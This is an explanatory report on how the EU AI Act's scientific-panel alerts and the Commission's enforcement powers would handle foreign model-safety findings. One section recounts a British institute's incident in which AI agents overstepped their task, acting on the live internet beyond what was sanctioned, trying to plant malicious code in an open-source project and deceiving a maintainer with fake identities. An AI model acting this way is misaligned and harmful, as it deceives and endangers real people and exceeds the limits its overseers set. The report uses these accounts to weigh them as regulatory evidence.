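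The US government had not softened its position by the autumn of 2026. Virkkunen acknowledged that it opposed international AI regulation on the grounds of innovation, and President Trump had dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google that summer, Trump, according to Soares, accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. That fine came under the Digital Markets Act, so his remark doesn't show what he thinks of the AI Act, but he would probably object at least as strongly to a similar fine for OpenAI.

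The developers' objections are more specific. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code of Practice because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He predicted that the Code would hold back both the development and release of frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. xAI accepted the safety chapter but said the rest was harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. Google signed but warned that slower approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said the Code imposed a disproportionate burden.

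Duplication is part of that burden. Even if an American developer has already tested its model, given the British and American institutes access to it and met the requirements of California's law on frontier AI, the Commission can still run its own evaluation. If the earlier tests were good, another round takes time and money and gives more people access to the company's most valuable secrets. The report that the Code requires before a release could also leave Europeans waiting for a product that Americans already use.

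Doubters also question whether the Commission should make decisions that affect people outside Europe. The toymaker in Shenzhen can make a separate batch for Europe, but a developer usually serves the same model to everyone. If the Commission asked it to retrain the model, the developer could pay to maintain a separate European version or change the model worldwide. A worldwide change would mean that officials in Brussels had decided what people in Chicago, who have no vote in Europe, can use. An American who takes this view can accept that a finding is correct and still think the developer and its own government should deal with it.

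American critics may doubt the Commission's motives too. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the new powers could worsen an already tense relationship while the Commission is pushing hard for technological sovereignty. A measure that kept an American model off the market would help European rivals such as Mistral, even if the Commission had acted only for safety.

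Some Europeans are also critical, although they worry mainly about their own economy. On 15 October 2026, 59 entrepreneurs, scientists and other leaders from the member states published an open letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). The first of its five priorities is "Simplification over Suffocation". In an earlier open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, companies and researchers warned that inconsistent decisions by regulators would deprive Europe of access to open models. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, certainty is hard to get partly because the Act also serves as a space for continual experiment and regulatory learning, which makes it less stable. A company that plans a large training run two years ahead can't be sure which rules will apply when the run finishes.

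### Five questions that divide the camps

Some of this is a quarrel about values, such as how much delay a safer model is worth. But much of it depends on five questions that the legal texts and the enforcement record can help to answer:

- **Does a qualified alert compel the Commission to act?** If the AI Office can read an alert and do nothing, the campaigners are right to worry about political will.
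- **Does foreign evidence count?** The Commission's supporters need it to carry weight in an EU case. The developers' complaint about duplication would also be weaker if the Commission could use existing tests and skip its own.
- **Does the Act cover unreleased models?** Pistillo and Andrš both treat this as open to argument, and the Hugging Face attack turned it into a practical problem.
- **Do the first months of enforcement show resolve?** The Commission has sent formal requests for information. Its critics want to know whether it will go further when a developer's answers are poor.
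- **Could the Commission really remove a model from the market?** The campaigners count on this threat and the American critics resent it, but it would mean little if the Commission lacked the legal power, the technical means or the nerve to carry it out.

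## How a scientific-panel alert works and whether it compels action

A qualified alert obliges the AI Office to make a decision, normally within two weeks, but not to take any action on the model. The Commission can close a warning from a majority of its own scientists without acting against the developer, and the rules on alerts don't require it to explain why. This answer depends on a few words in two legal texts. The Act's preamble describes alerts in stronger terms, and general EU law might fill some of the gaps in the rules, so both need checking before the campaigners can make this claim.

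### Two grounds for an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert if it "has reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk label.

Suspicion is a low standard, and a published test by a foreign institute could meet it. The first ground also requires the risk to be "concrete", which is harder to show. A report that a particular model wrote working attacks on software used in European hospitals would probably be enough, but a general worry that models are getting better at hacking would not. Article 90 doesn't define "Union level", but presumably the panel has to explain how the danger would reach the EU, which is easy for a model on sale there.

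The first ground may cover more than systemic risk, since it applies to any general-purpose model and uses the word "risk" alone. If so, the panel could send an alert about a small or ageing model that falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk. But Article 90 is titled "Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, which lists the panel's tasks, refers to "possible systemic risks at Union level". Even on the wider reading, the Commission could test a model to investigate systemic risks only if the model is classified as having systemic risk. For any other model, it would have to start with the developer's documents.

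The second ground does not require the panel to identify a harm. If a developer declares training compute just under the threshold, the panel could point to benchmark results that match those of the leading models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission may then designate the model, which brings the extra duties for systemic risk.

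An alert must give reasons and contain at least:

- the provider's point of contact
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative

A few well-argued pages about a published foreign report could meet these requirements. The panel doesn't need its own test results or documents from the developer.

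### From a draft to 31 votes

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the regulation on the panel, sets out the rest of the procedure. Suppose an American evaluator reports that an openly published Chinese model gives working help with making a dangerous pathogen, and a few panel members think the AI Office should step in. Under Article 7 of the regulation, members may decide "at any time" to prepare an alert on their own initiative. The Commission usually chooses which members carry out a task, after consulting the chair, but members can start preparing an alert without the Commission. The Office therefore can't prevent an alert by not requesting one.

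If at least three members request a hearing, the chair may also ask the panel's Secretariat to organise one with outside parties, but doesn't have to. The evaluator could explain how it tested the model, and the developer could reply. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing could make a concern public before the panel votes.

Article 18 then requires a decision by "at least a simple majority of the members" of the panel, which means 31 of 60. Because the threshold is based on total membership, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If only 40 members voted and 30 of them supported the alert, it would fail. Conflicts of interest could increase the share of remaining members whose support is needed. The regulation does not settle whether members who have to stand aside still count towards the 60. If six stood aside but still counted,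 the alert would need 31 of the remaining 54, or about 57%.

Under Article 8, the panel's rules of procedure must cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used this method for alerts, members who did not reply would help an alert pass. It is doubtful, though, that silence satisfies Article 18. Even if it does, an alert with 12 explicit supporters and 48 members who did not reply would carry little weight with the AI Office.

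An earlier draft of the regulation required a qualified majority, which is a higher share than half. A two-thirds rule, for example, would have required 40 votes. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called this "an unnecessarily high bar" because an alert would not automatically lead to a systemic-risk designation. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also warned that a qualified majority would make deadlock more likely. The final text has the simple majority it wanted. The institute's argument is awkward for people who want strong alerts, because it justified an easier vote by the alert's limited effect.

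### Two weeks, unless the Office asks for more

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can correct or withdraw it there. Under Article 19, the AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to launch measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which range from requests for information to withdrawal from the market. It has two weeks from the day it receives the "complete" alert.

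If the Office asks for additional information before it decides, its deadline can move considerably, because the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. If the panel sends its alert about the Chinese model on 1 March, the Office should decide by 15 March. Suppose that on 14 March it asks for the raw data behind the American report, and the panel needs three weeks to get them. The alert becomes complete on 4 April and the new deadline is 18 April, 48 days after the panel sent it.

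The regulation does not limit the number of such questions or provide for the panel being unable to answer them. The American evaluator has no obligation to the panel and may have promised the developer confidentiality, so the panel might never get the raw data. The Office would presumably have to accept this at some point and decide on the evidence it had. If the Office missed the deadline, the alert would neither lapse nor turn into an investigation.

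The Office must inform the AI Board before it launches a measure, but neither Article 90 nor the panel regulation expressly requires it to tell the Board when it closes an alert. This is odd, because Article 16 of the regulation requires the Office to report regularly to the Board on a less important matter, the panel's requests for company documents and their outcomes. In practice, the Board would probably hear about a closed alert, since its tasks under the Act include issuing opinions on alerts.

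When the Office acts, the Secretariat consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur (the member who leads the work) and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. The panel has no comparable role if the Office closes the alert. It could adopt a second alert with new facts, which would start another two-week period, but it would need 31 votes again.

### "Shall" decide, "may" act

Article 19 requires the Office to evaluate an alert and decide whether to take measures, using "shall" for both steps. If the Office decides against measures, it "shall close the qualified alert". Article 90 of the Act makes any step that could affect the developer optional. After an alert, the Commission "may exercise" its powers to assess the matter. The regulation expressly allows the Office to close an alert, so the Office breaks no rule merely by doing so.

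The best text for the opposite view is *Recital 163*, in the Act's preamble, which refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". A campaigner could argue that lawmakers expected an investigation to follow, and that the Office should need a good reason to refuse one. But a recital can only help to interpret an unclear article, and "may exercise" is fairly clear. The Office's two-week evaluation could also count as a follow-up, which would make the two texts consistent.

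Leaving the Commission this choice is reasonable because the panel acts on suspicion, often without having heard from the developer. A duty to test every model the panel warned about could occupy the Commission's unit of 36 people for months, perhaps because of one badly designed foreign experiment. It would also strengthen the American complaint that the EU interferes too readily with other countries' products. But the officials who decide whether a warning deserves their limited time would also have to do the testing, and they answer to a Commission that needs good relations with the US government. A duty to give reasons would have addressed much of that concern while leaving the decision to the Office.

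An alert on the second ground would naturally lead to a designation under Article 52, but Article 19 lists only measures under Articles 91 to 93. On a literal reading of Article 19, the Office could designate a model, which adds considerably to its provider's duties, and still have to "close" the alert because it launched none of the listed measures. A count of closed alerts, if the Commission ever published one, could therefore be misleading.

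The Commission can also use its powers without an alert, and an alert does not guarantee an investigation. In practice, an alert confronts the Office with a dated question and leaves a written record. If the Commission closed the alert about the Chinese model and somebody later used the model to make a pathogen, it could not claim that nobody had warned it. Officials would probably think hard before taking that risk, even though the word "may" leaves the decision to them.

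### Reasons and publicity

When the AI Office refuses to obtain company documents for the panel, Article 16 requires it to notify the panel, "stating the reasons for refusal". Article 14 also requires the Office to give reasons when it turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help. Article 19 does not expressly require reasons for closing an alert. A lawyer might read that omission as deliberate, since the drafters required reasons in two earlier articles.

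General EU law might still require the Commission to give reasons for closing an alert. The EU treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. These rules probably apply if a closure is a decision with legal effects, but they may not if it is an internal step between the Commission and its own advisers. No EU court has had to decide that question for qualified alerts.

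The public might not learn of an alert. Article 12 requires the Secretariat to publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", but does not mention alerts. An alert is arguably a kind of opinion, because alerting the Office is among the tasks for which Article 12 requires publication, and because the article begins with a general commitment to transparency. The Future of Life Institute had proposed listing alerts separately among the items to be published, with details that would identify the model or its provider left out. It also wanted the Office to publish a summary of its decision on each alert. Neither proposal is in the final text.

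Even if Article 12 does cover alerts, the Secretariat may withhold whatever would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". An alert that relied on a public report from London would contain little of the first two. The exception for strategic interests is vaguer, and officials could be tempted to use it during a trade dispute. Panel members can't leak what is withheld, because they sign a declaration of confidentiality and the Commission may dismiss them for breaking it. Journalists and researchers could request an alert under the EU's law on access to documents, but that law also has exceptions for investigations and commercial interests.

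The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, mentions no alert, although the panel had by then contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel had most likely not issued an alert. But the Commission could have received one and closed it without telling the public, because no duty clearly required it to do so.

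### Whether a court could step in

A court case over an ignored alert would be unprecedented, and the outcome would depend on who sued and what they challenged. The EU treaties have different rules for challenging a failure to decide and a decision not to act.

If the Commission made no decision within the two weeks, a member state or the European Parliament could bring an action for failure to act, but only after calling on the Commission to act and waiting two months. By then the Commission could end the dispute by closing the alert, since the action concerns only whether it made a decision, not what it decided.

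Once the Office had closed the alert, the claimant would need to ask the court to annul the closure. The Commission would probably reply that closing an alert from its own advisers changes nobody's legal position, so there is nothing to annul. Even if the case got past that objection, judges usually give the Commission wide discretion in technical matters and look for a clear error, a missing step or inadequate reasoning. If the claimant won, the Commission would have to make a fresh decision on the alert, but it could close it again with better reasons.

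Private claimants would find it harder to sue. A company, institute or individual must normally show that the decision was addressed to them or affects them directly and individually. The American evaluator whose report prompted the alert could hardly show this, and neither could a hospital that feared a cyberattack. A firm that builds products on the model is in a somewhat better position, because the Act lets it lodge its own complaint, and EU courts have allowed complainants in competition cases to challenge a rejection. The panel is an advisory group without a separate legal personality, so it probably can't sue. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions, would be cheaper and more realistic, but the Ombudsman can only make recommendations.

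### Documents, time and money

The panel has no power over developers. If it wants to see a company's internal tests, it has to ask the AI Office, and the Commission then sends the provider a request for information. Only a rapporteur can ask, and one third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise the request. The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than the task needs.

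The regulation lets panel members start an alert themselves, but they cannot appoint the required rapporteur. Article 7 has the Commission appoint the rapporteur in consultation with the chair, while Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat. The AI Office runs the Secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Under either article, members who want to check a developer's files before warning the Office need its cooperation first.

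The Office has two weeks to deal with a complete request, and may also pause that period by asking questions. It weighs the request against the developer's interest in protecting its trade secrets. Even if it finds the request necessary and proportionate, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, so it also has some discretion at this stage.

If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the contributors can read them, for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise in writing to use them only for the stated purpose, and must describe how they will be kept safe. A task normally has one rapporteur and two contributors, so at least 28 of the 31 members who adopt an alert would be voting on evidence they had not seen. They would have to trust three colleagues who could not simply circulate the documents. Because everyone can read a published report, a good public test from London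 or California could be more useful for winning 31 votes than the developer's own confidential results.

Lack of time may limit the panel more than any of these rules. The Commission pays members only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. It reimburses travel, within its budget, but members who draft an alert on their own initiative are unpaid, as are those who read the draft, check the evidence and vote. Most members have full-time jobs elsewhere, and a careful alert about a leading model could take weeks. The payment rule therefore gives members more incentive to do the work the Office wants than to draft warnings it might find inconvenient.

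### The sixty members

The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and closed them in mid-September, but did not announce the result until June 2026. The panel regulation requires at least one and at most three members from each EU country. The same limits apply to countries in the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) that belong to the European Economic Area.

The European Commission's page about the panel lists all 60 members by nationality. Of these, 47 come from the EU, one from Iceland, one from Norway and none from Liechtenstein. That total of 49 is one more than the minimum of 48. All 27 EU member states have at least one member, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each. The other 11 members are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one person each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Switzerland belongs to EFTA but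 not to the European Economic Area, so its member takes one of the places for the rest of the world.

The national quotas are less restrictive than they look because they apply to members' nationality, not where they work. According to *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*, an article on the Italian technology news site Key4biz, one of the three Italian members works at Oxford and another at Cambridge. Only Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome lives and works in Italy. The panel also includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and a few people who work for organisations that test models. The European Commission says the panel's expertise includes capability evaluation, offensive cyber risks, the security of providers and the measurement of training compute. These are the right subjects for judging a foreign finding,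 but the list doesn't show how many members could critique a difficult experiment in detail.

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the panel regulation, a majority of members recommends the two, and the Commission appoints them. Ó hÉigeartaigh is an Irish researcher at Cambridge who works on the risks of advanced AI. Moës, a Belgian economist, has led The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the November letter that demanded full enforcement of the Act. The chair can influence an alert by asking for a hearing or advising on who should be rapporteur, but cannot veto an alert or send one alone.

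The independence rules are mainly about providers. During their two-year term, members may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interest that people might reasonably see as a problem, including those of close family. A former OpenAI employee could join. A member who holds shares in a developer would have to declare them, but the regulation does not expressly require them to sell.

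In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, told the Commission that AI companies had invested heavily in "capturing academia" to influence regulators indirectly, and that only a panel without any conflicts would be safe. Zenner was less worried about such ties and pointed out that the best people in the field often have research grants from industry, contracts to attack models in search of weaknesses, or policy work. The regulation is closer to Zenner's view. A research grant is often a contract between a company and a university, so the professor who benefits from it might only have to declare it. Since most members work at universities, a developer's critics may find plenty to question in those declarations, and so may the developer if a rival funded the research.

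The panel's independence from the Commission gets less attention. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but the Commission selects them, decides whether to renew them and can dismiss them for breaking the rules. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, is also on the list of panel members. Unless he stood aside, he could vote on an alert and then advise the Office on whether to close it. The Secretariat is responsible for managing such conflicts, and one vote in a panel of 60 will seldom matter, but either side could easily raise the issue.

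### The missing rules of procedure

The rules of procedure could settle several of these points. Article 18 lets the panel add "more specific procedures" for alerts, such as a minimum number of drafters, time to read the evidence, or a rule on whether members with a conflict count towards the 60. Article 12 requires the Secretariat to publish the rules without undue delay. The European Commission's page about the panel, last updated before the November meeting on 5 November, linked to the members' declarations and biographies but not to any rules of procedure. The Advisory Forum, a separate body in which companies and civil society advise the Commission, adopted its own rules of procedure on 16 November, according to Uuk.

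The panel can't write its rules alone, because the Secretariat has to propose them and agree to the final version. The AI Office is half of the Secretariat, so it has a say in how difficult it will be to send it a warning. That may be harmless, since somebody has to make the procedure workable and the Office can't change the majority in Article 18. But choosing a silence procedure could by itself decide whether an alert needs 31 people to say yes or only enough of them not to object.

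## Whether test results from abroad can be used in an EU case

A foreign test result can be enough to start an EU case, but the Commission needs its own evaluation before it can ask a developer to mitigate a systemic risk. The Act gives foreign findings no automatic effect, so if a British institute publishes a conclusion that a model is dangerous, that alone doesn't oblige the Commission to agree or the developer to change the model.

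The Act does not exclude test results from abroad. According to the European Commission's text of Article 90, an alert can include information the panel has "gathered on its own initiative", such as a report that a member read online. EU courts generally judge evidence by its reliability, whatever country it comes from. The Commission could therefore cite a foreign report in a decision, and the developer could challenge the report's methods.

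### How much evidence each step needs

| Step | What the rules require | Is a foreign report enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that the model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk label | Yes |
| Request for information | A stated legal basis and purpose | Yes |
| Evaluation of a model with systemic risk | The aim of investigating systemic risks at Union level | Yes |
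| Interim measures | An urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement | Possibly |
| Request to mitigate a systemic risk | A serious and substantiated concern arising from the Commission's own evaluation | No |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent infringement, or a refusal to cooperate | Probably not |

The Act doesn't define "reason to suspect" or "serious and substantiated concern", so the difference between them has to come from the ordinary meaning of the words. A suspicion can be reasonable and still be wrong, so the panel could send an alert after reading one careful report and finding no obvious flaw in it. A substantiated concern needs evidence that holds up when the developer's engineers examine it. Neither phrase requires proof that the harm will probably happen.

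The bigger obstacle is that the concern must come from an EU evaluation, according to the European Commission's text of Article 93. The Commission may be able to meet this requirement by asking the people who made the foreign finding to repeat their tests on its behalf, since the outside experts it can hire for its evaluation do not have to be European. The result would then be an EU evaluation. The experts' contracts with developers would not automatically rule them out. The European Commission's implementing regulation also requires it to assess whether the experts can keep the developer's information secure.

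### A British test that went wrong

In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a danger it had discovered by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise to compare two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for testing hacking skills. In each run, an AI agent (a model working alone over many steps) had to solve a security challenge. AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

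In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and a single GPT-5.6 Sol run took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

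Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. Neither percentage reliably estimates how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

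In an EU case, the report would be good evidence that Mythos 5 can deceive strangers to reach a goal without being told to deceive them. That matters to whether the model carries systemic risk, because a capability exists even if a filter usually blocks it. The report is much weaker evidence that Anthropic failed to mitigate the risk, because AISI had removed one of the main safeguards. Anthropic could reply that nobody can buy the model in that configuration, which AISI confirms. The Commission would then have to show that the safeguards can fail, or that people with privileged access use the model without them.

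AISI is also unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. An agent that mistakes real people for part of a test is still dangerous to them, but the solution might be to improve the test environment rather than change the model.

The Commission would also have to show a risk to the EU. Open-source software can have users anywhere, so this should be possible, but an alert would be more convincing if it identified European organisations that rely on the targeted project.

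### What the Kimi K3 tests would prove

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models. In April 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its most recent assessment of a Chinese model appears to be a joint one with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and updated it on 12 August.

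One of the two main tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks are based on flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyberattack in June. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack, while the leading models reached it in an average of 20 tasks.

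The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from less than 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. They note that the simulated network had no active defenders.

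The assessment also shows that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, evidence about mitigation that the British incident report lacks. The Commission could use this to ask Moonshot what safeguards it had built in and why they had not worked. Showing a risk to the EU would also be easier, since Europeans use Chrome every day.

The assessment's findings on capability could also help Moonshot. Systemic risk under the Act depends on whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the institutes found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models at cyberattacks. If Kimi K3 passed the compute threshold, Moonshot could cite these results to argue for an exception. The argument might fail because cyberattack is only one field and the institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests.

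Kimi K3 probably passes the threshold. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its successor, which Moonshot made by training Kimi K3 further, has three trillion parameters. Many models of this size use only some of their parameters for each token. If Kimi K3 used a tenth of them, training would pass 10^25 operations after about 5.6 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^11)), which is not a large amount for a leading model.

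Another problem for the Commission is that the tested model has a successor. The institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, but Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October and has since published its weights, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Franzen describes particularly large improvements in tasks that require repeated coding, tool use and debugging. Hacking also requires these skills, so the July results may understate what the new model can do. Moonshot could object that tests of Kimi K3 prove nothing about K3.1 Pro. The Commission could answer that K3.1 Pro was developed from Kimi K3, or it could download the new model and run ExploitBench, which is public.

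### The British finding as a hypothetical case

Suppose a few panel members had read the AISI report in August 2026 and wanted it to lead to a binding request for better safeguards on Mythos 5. Their case could have stopped at any of these points:

1. The members draft an alert. The case stops if nobody has time for this unpaid work, or if the draft contains only a general worry about AI agents.
2. The panel votes. It stops if the alert gets fewer than 31 votes, perhaps because members want to wait for the independent review that AISI intends to arrange with METR.
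3. The AI Office decides whether to act. It can close the alert, for example because it is already asking Anthropic about other incidents.
4. The Commission requests Anthropic's documents. The case may stop if they show that the company had assessed this danger and that its safeguards block it in normal use. It may also stop if Anthropic doesn't sell Mythos 5 in the EU, depending on how far the Act covers such models.
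5. The AI Office evaluates the model. To investigate systemic risk, it first needs the model to be classified as carrying one. The case may stop if the tests don't reproduce the behaviour.
6. The Commission assesses the results. It may conclude that the concern isn't serious and substantiated, or that the danger exists only in badly designed tests.
7. The Commission requests safeguards. It can still decide against this, and if it goes ahead, Anthropic can challenge the request in court. If Anthropic offers commitments instead and the Commission makes them binding, the finding has led to an enforceable duty after all.

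The Commission could skip the first three points by opening the case itself, but it would still need the evaluation, which may be the hardest part technically.

Mythos 5 misbehaved while it had open internet access. AISI now plans to control that access more tightly and monitor its tests as they run. The Commission would surely want similar precautions, because an EU evaluation that targeted real people would be a scandal. But with restricted access, the model might be unable to repeat the behaviour, and its developer could present the clean result as proof that the model was never dangerous.

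Even with the same setup, a short evaluation could miss the behaviour. If Mythos 5's true rate of misbehaviour were 21% and the runs were independent, the Office would have about a 10% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in ten runs (0.79^10 ≈ 0.1). At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of one in 35, it would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

The Office would also have to decide whether to test the model with its filters on. That would show what customers can do with the model, while testing without the filters would show what happens if they fail. Running both tests would answer Anthropic's strongest objection to the British report, but it would take more of a small team's time.

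### Secret results and confidentiality agreements

Both findings are public, but many others are not. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. The firm's report had no comparable figures for American developers, some of which have published safety reports for major models.

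A tester who promised a developer confidentiality in return for early access may be unable to tell the panel about a danger. The Code of Practice calls for signatories to include outside evaluators' reports in the model reports they send to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

The Commission's best way to get the results is probably to ask the developer. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and a British institute does not excuse the developer from answering a request for information under Article 91. Testers usually share their results with the developer, so the Commission can demand the developer's copy. It could ask for all outside evaluations of the model, so it doesn't need to know that a particular test took place.

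Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Under the European Commission's *Recital 167*, everyone involved in applying the Act should protect trade secrets, security interests and legal proceedings.

AISI and CAISI may not count as regulatory authorities. AISI is part of a British government department and cannot order developers to do anything. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops standards and measurement methods but does not regulate companies. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission is not allowed to send the developer's secrets to either body, even under a confidentiality arrangement.

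The Commission could receive results from AISI in London more easily than it could send information back, since British law and AISI's own agreements determine what AISI can send. If the Commission obtained Anthropic's internal logs and wanted AISI to compare them with its own logs, the Commission would have to satisfy Article 78 or get Anthropic's consent. Anthropic might well agree, because AISI says the company is helping it investigate the incident, but a less cooperative developer could refuse.

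A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. Publishing a trade secret exposes it to every competitor, whereas a regulator must protect it by law. The distinction matters for foreign findings because most of the useful exchanges would be unpublished and between officials.

Some tests also lose their value if developers see them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale withholds the test data so that models cannot learn the questions in advance. It tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that the information could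 be used for harm.

If the European Commission relied on a confidential test from abroad to fine a developer, it would have to balance the need for secrecy against the developer's right to defend itself. The Commission's implementing regulation lets it withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, even from the developer's outside lawyers and experts, if disclosure would do too much harm. But a court would probably give little weight to a test that nobody on the developer's side had been able to examine.

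### Panel members whose employers test models

Some panel members have ties to the organisations that produce foreign findings. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, both of which have tested models for developers. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, the evaluator that AISI wants to review its incident. Their experience could help the panel judge a difficult test, but their ties could also create conflicts of interest.

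The panel regulation limits members' contracts with providers, but those limits don't expressly cover a contract between a provider and a member's employer. Members should probably still declare one. An employer's name alone, in the declarations the European Commission publishes, would not be enough to judge a conflict over a particular alert. The panel would also need to know whether the employer had tested that model, who had paid for the work and what the employer had promised to keep secret.

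Such a conflict could bias a member for or against an alert. A member whose employer needs early access to models may hesitate to offend a developer, while one whose employer made the finding may want the panel to endorse it. If METR reviewed the AISI incident, a METR employee on the panel might have to vote on an alert based partly on a colleague's work. The Secretariat would have to decide whether that member should stand aside, and the panel could lose one of the people who understood the evidence best.

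The rules are stricter for experts who carry out the Commission's evaluations, because the Commission must also consider their recent contracts. The same person could therefore be free to vote on an alert but unsuitable for testing the model. If the Commission chooses a panel member for an evaluation, its panel regulation requires it to check whether this would compromise the member's current work for the panel and, if so, to give that panel work to someone else.

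### Reports and complaints from other people

The duty to report serious incidents would probably not cover the AISI incident, because the attempts failed and AISI has found no resulting harm. A developer could report such a result voluntarily, and a signatory to the Code should consider it when next reviewing the model's risks.

People with a professional connection to a provider, including engineers and contractors, can report directly to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). They can remain anonymous, write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An outside tester working under contract would arguably qualify, so the Office could receive a result that a confidentiality agreement had kept from the public. EU law protects whistleblowers, but that might not stop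 a developer from suing a tester in California for breach of contract.

The general complaints tool would be less useful. It accepts complaints about AI systems under the Office's authority, but not about the duties of model providers, so a member of the public who reads the British report can't use it to claim that Anthropic neglected its duty to mitigate systemic risk. Complainants also have to identify themselves.

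A company that builds its product on a model can also complain about the model's provider through a separate procedure. It must explain why it qualifies to complain, give its reasons and, where possible, attach evidence, which could include a foreign test report. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, the implementing regulation requires the Commission to hear the company before closing them. The company could have more say in this respect than the 31 scientists behind an alert, although it might not want a public dispute with the supplier of its most important component.

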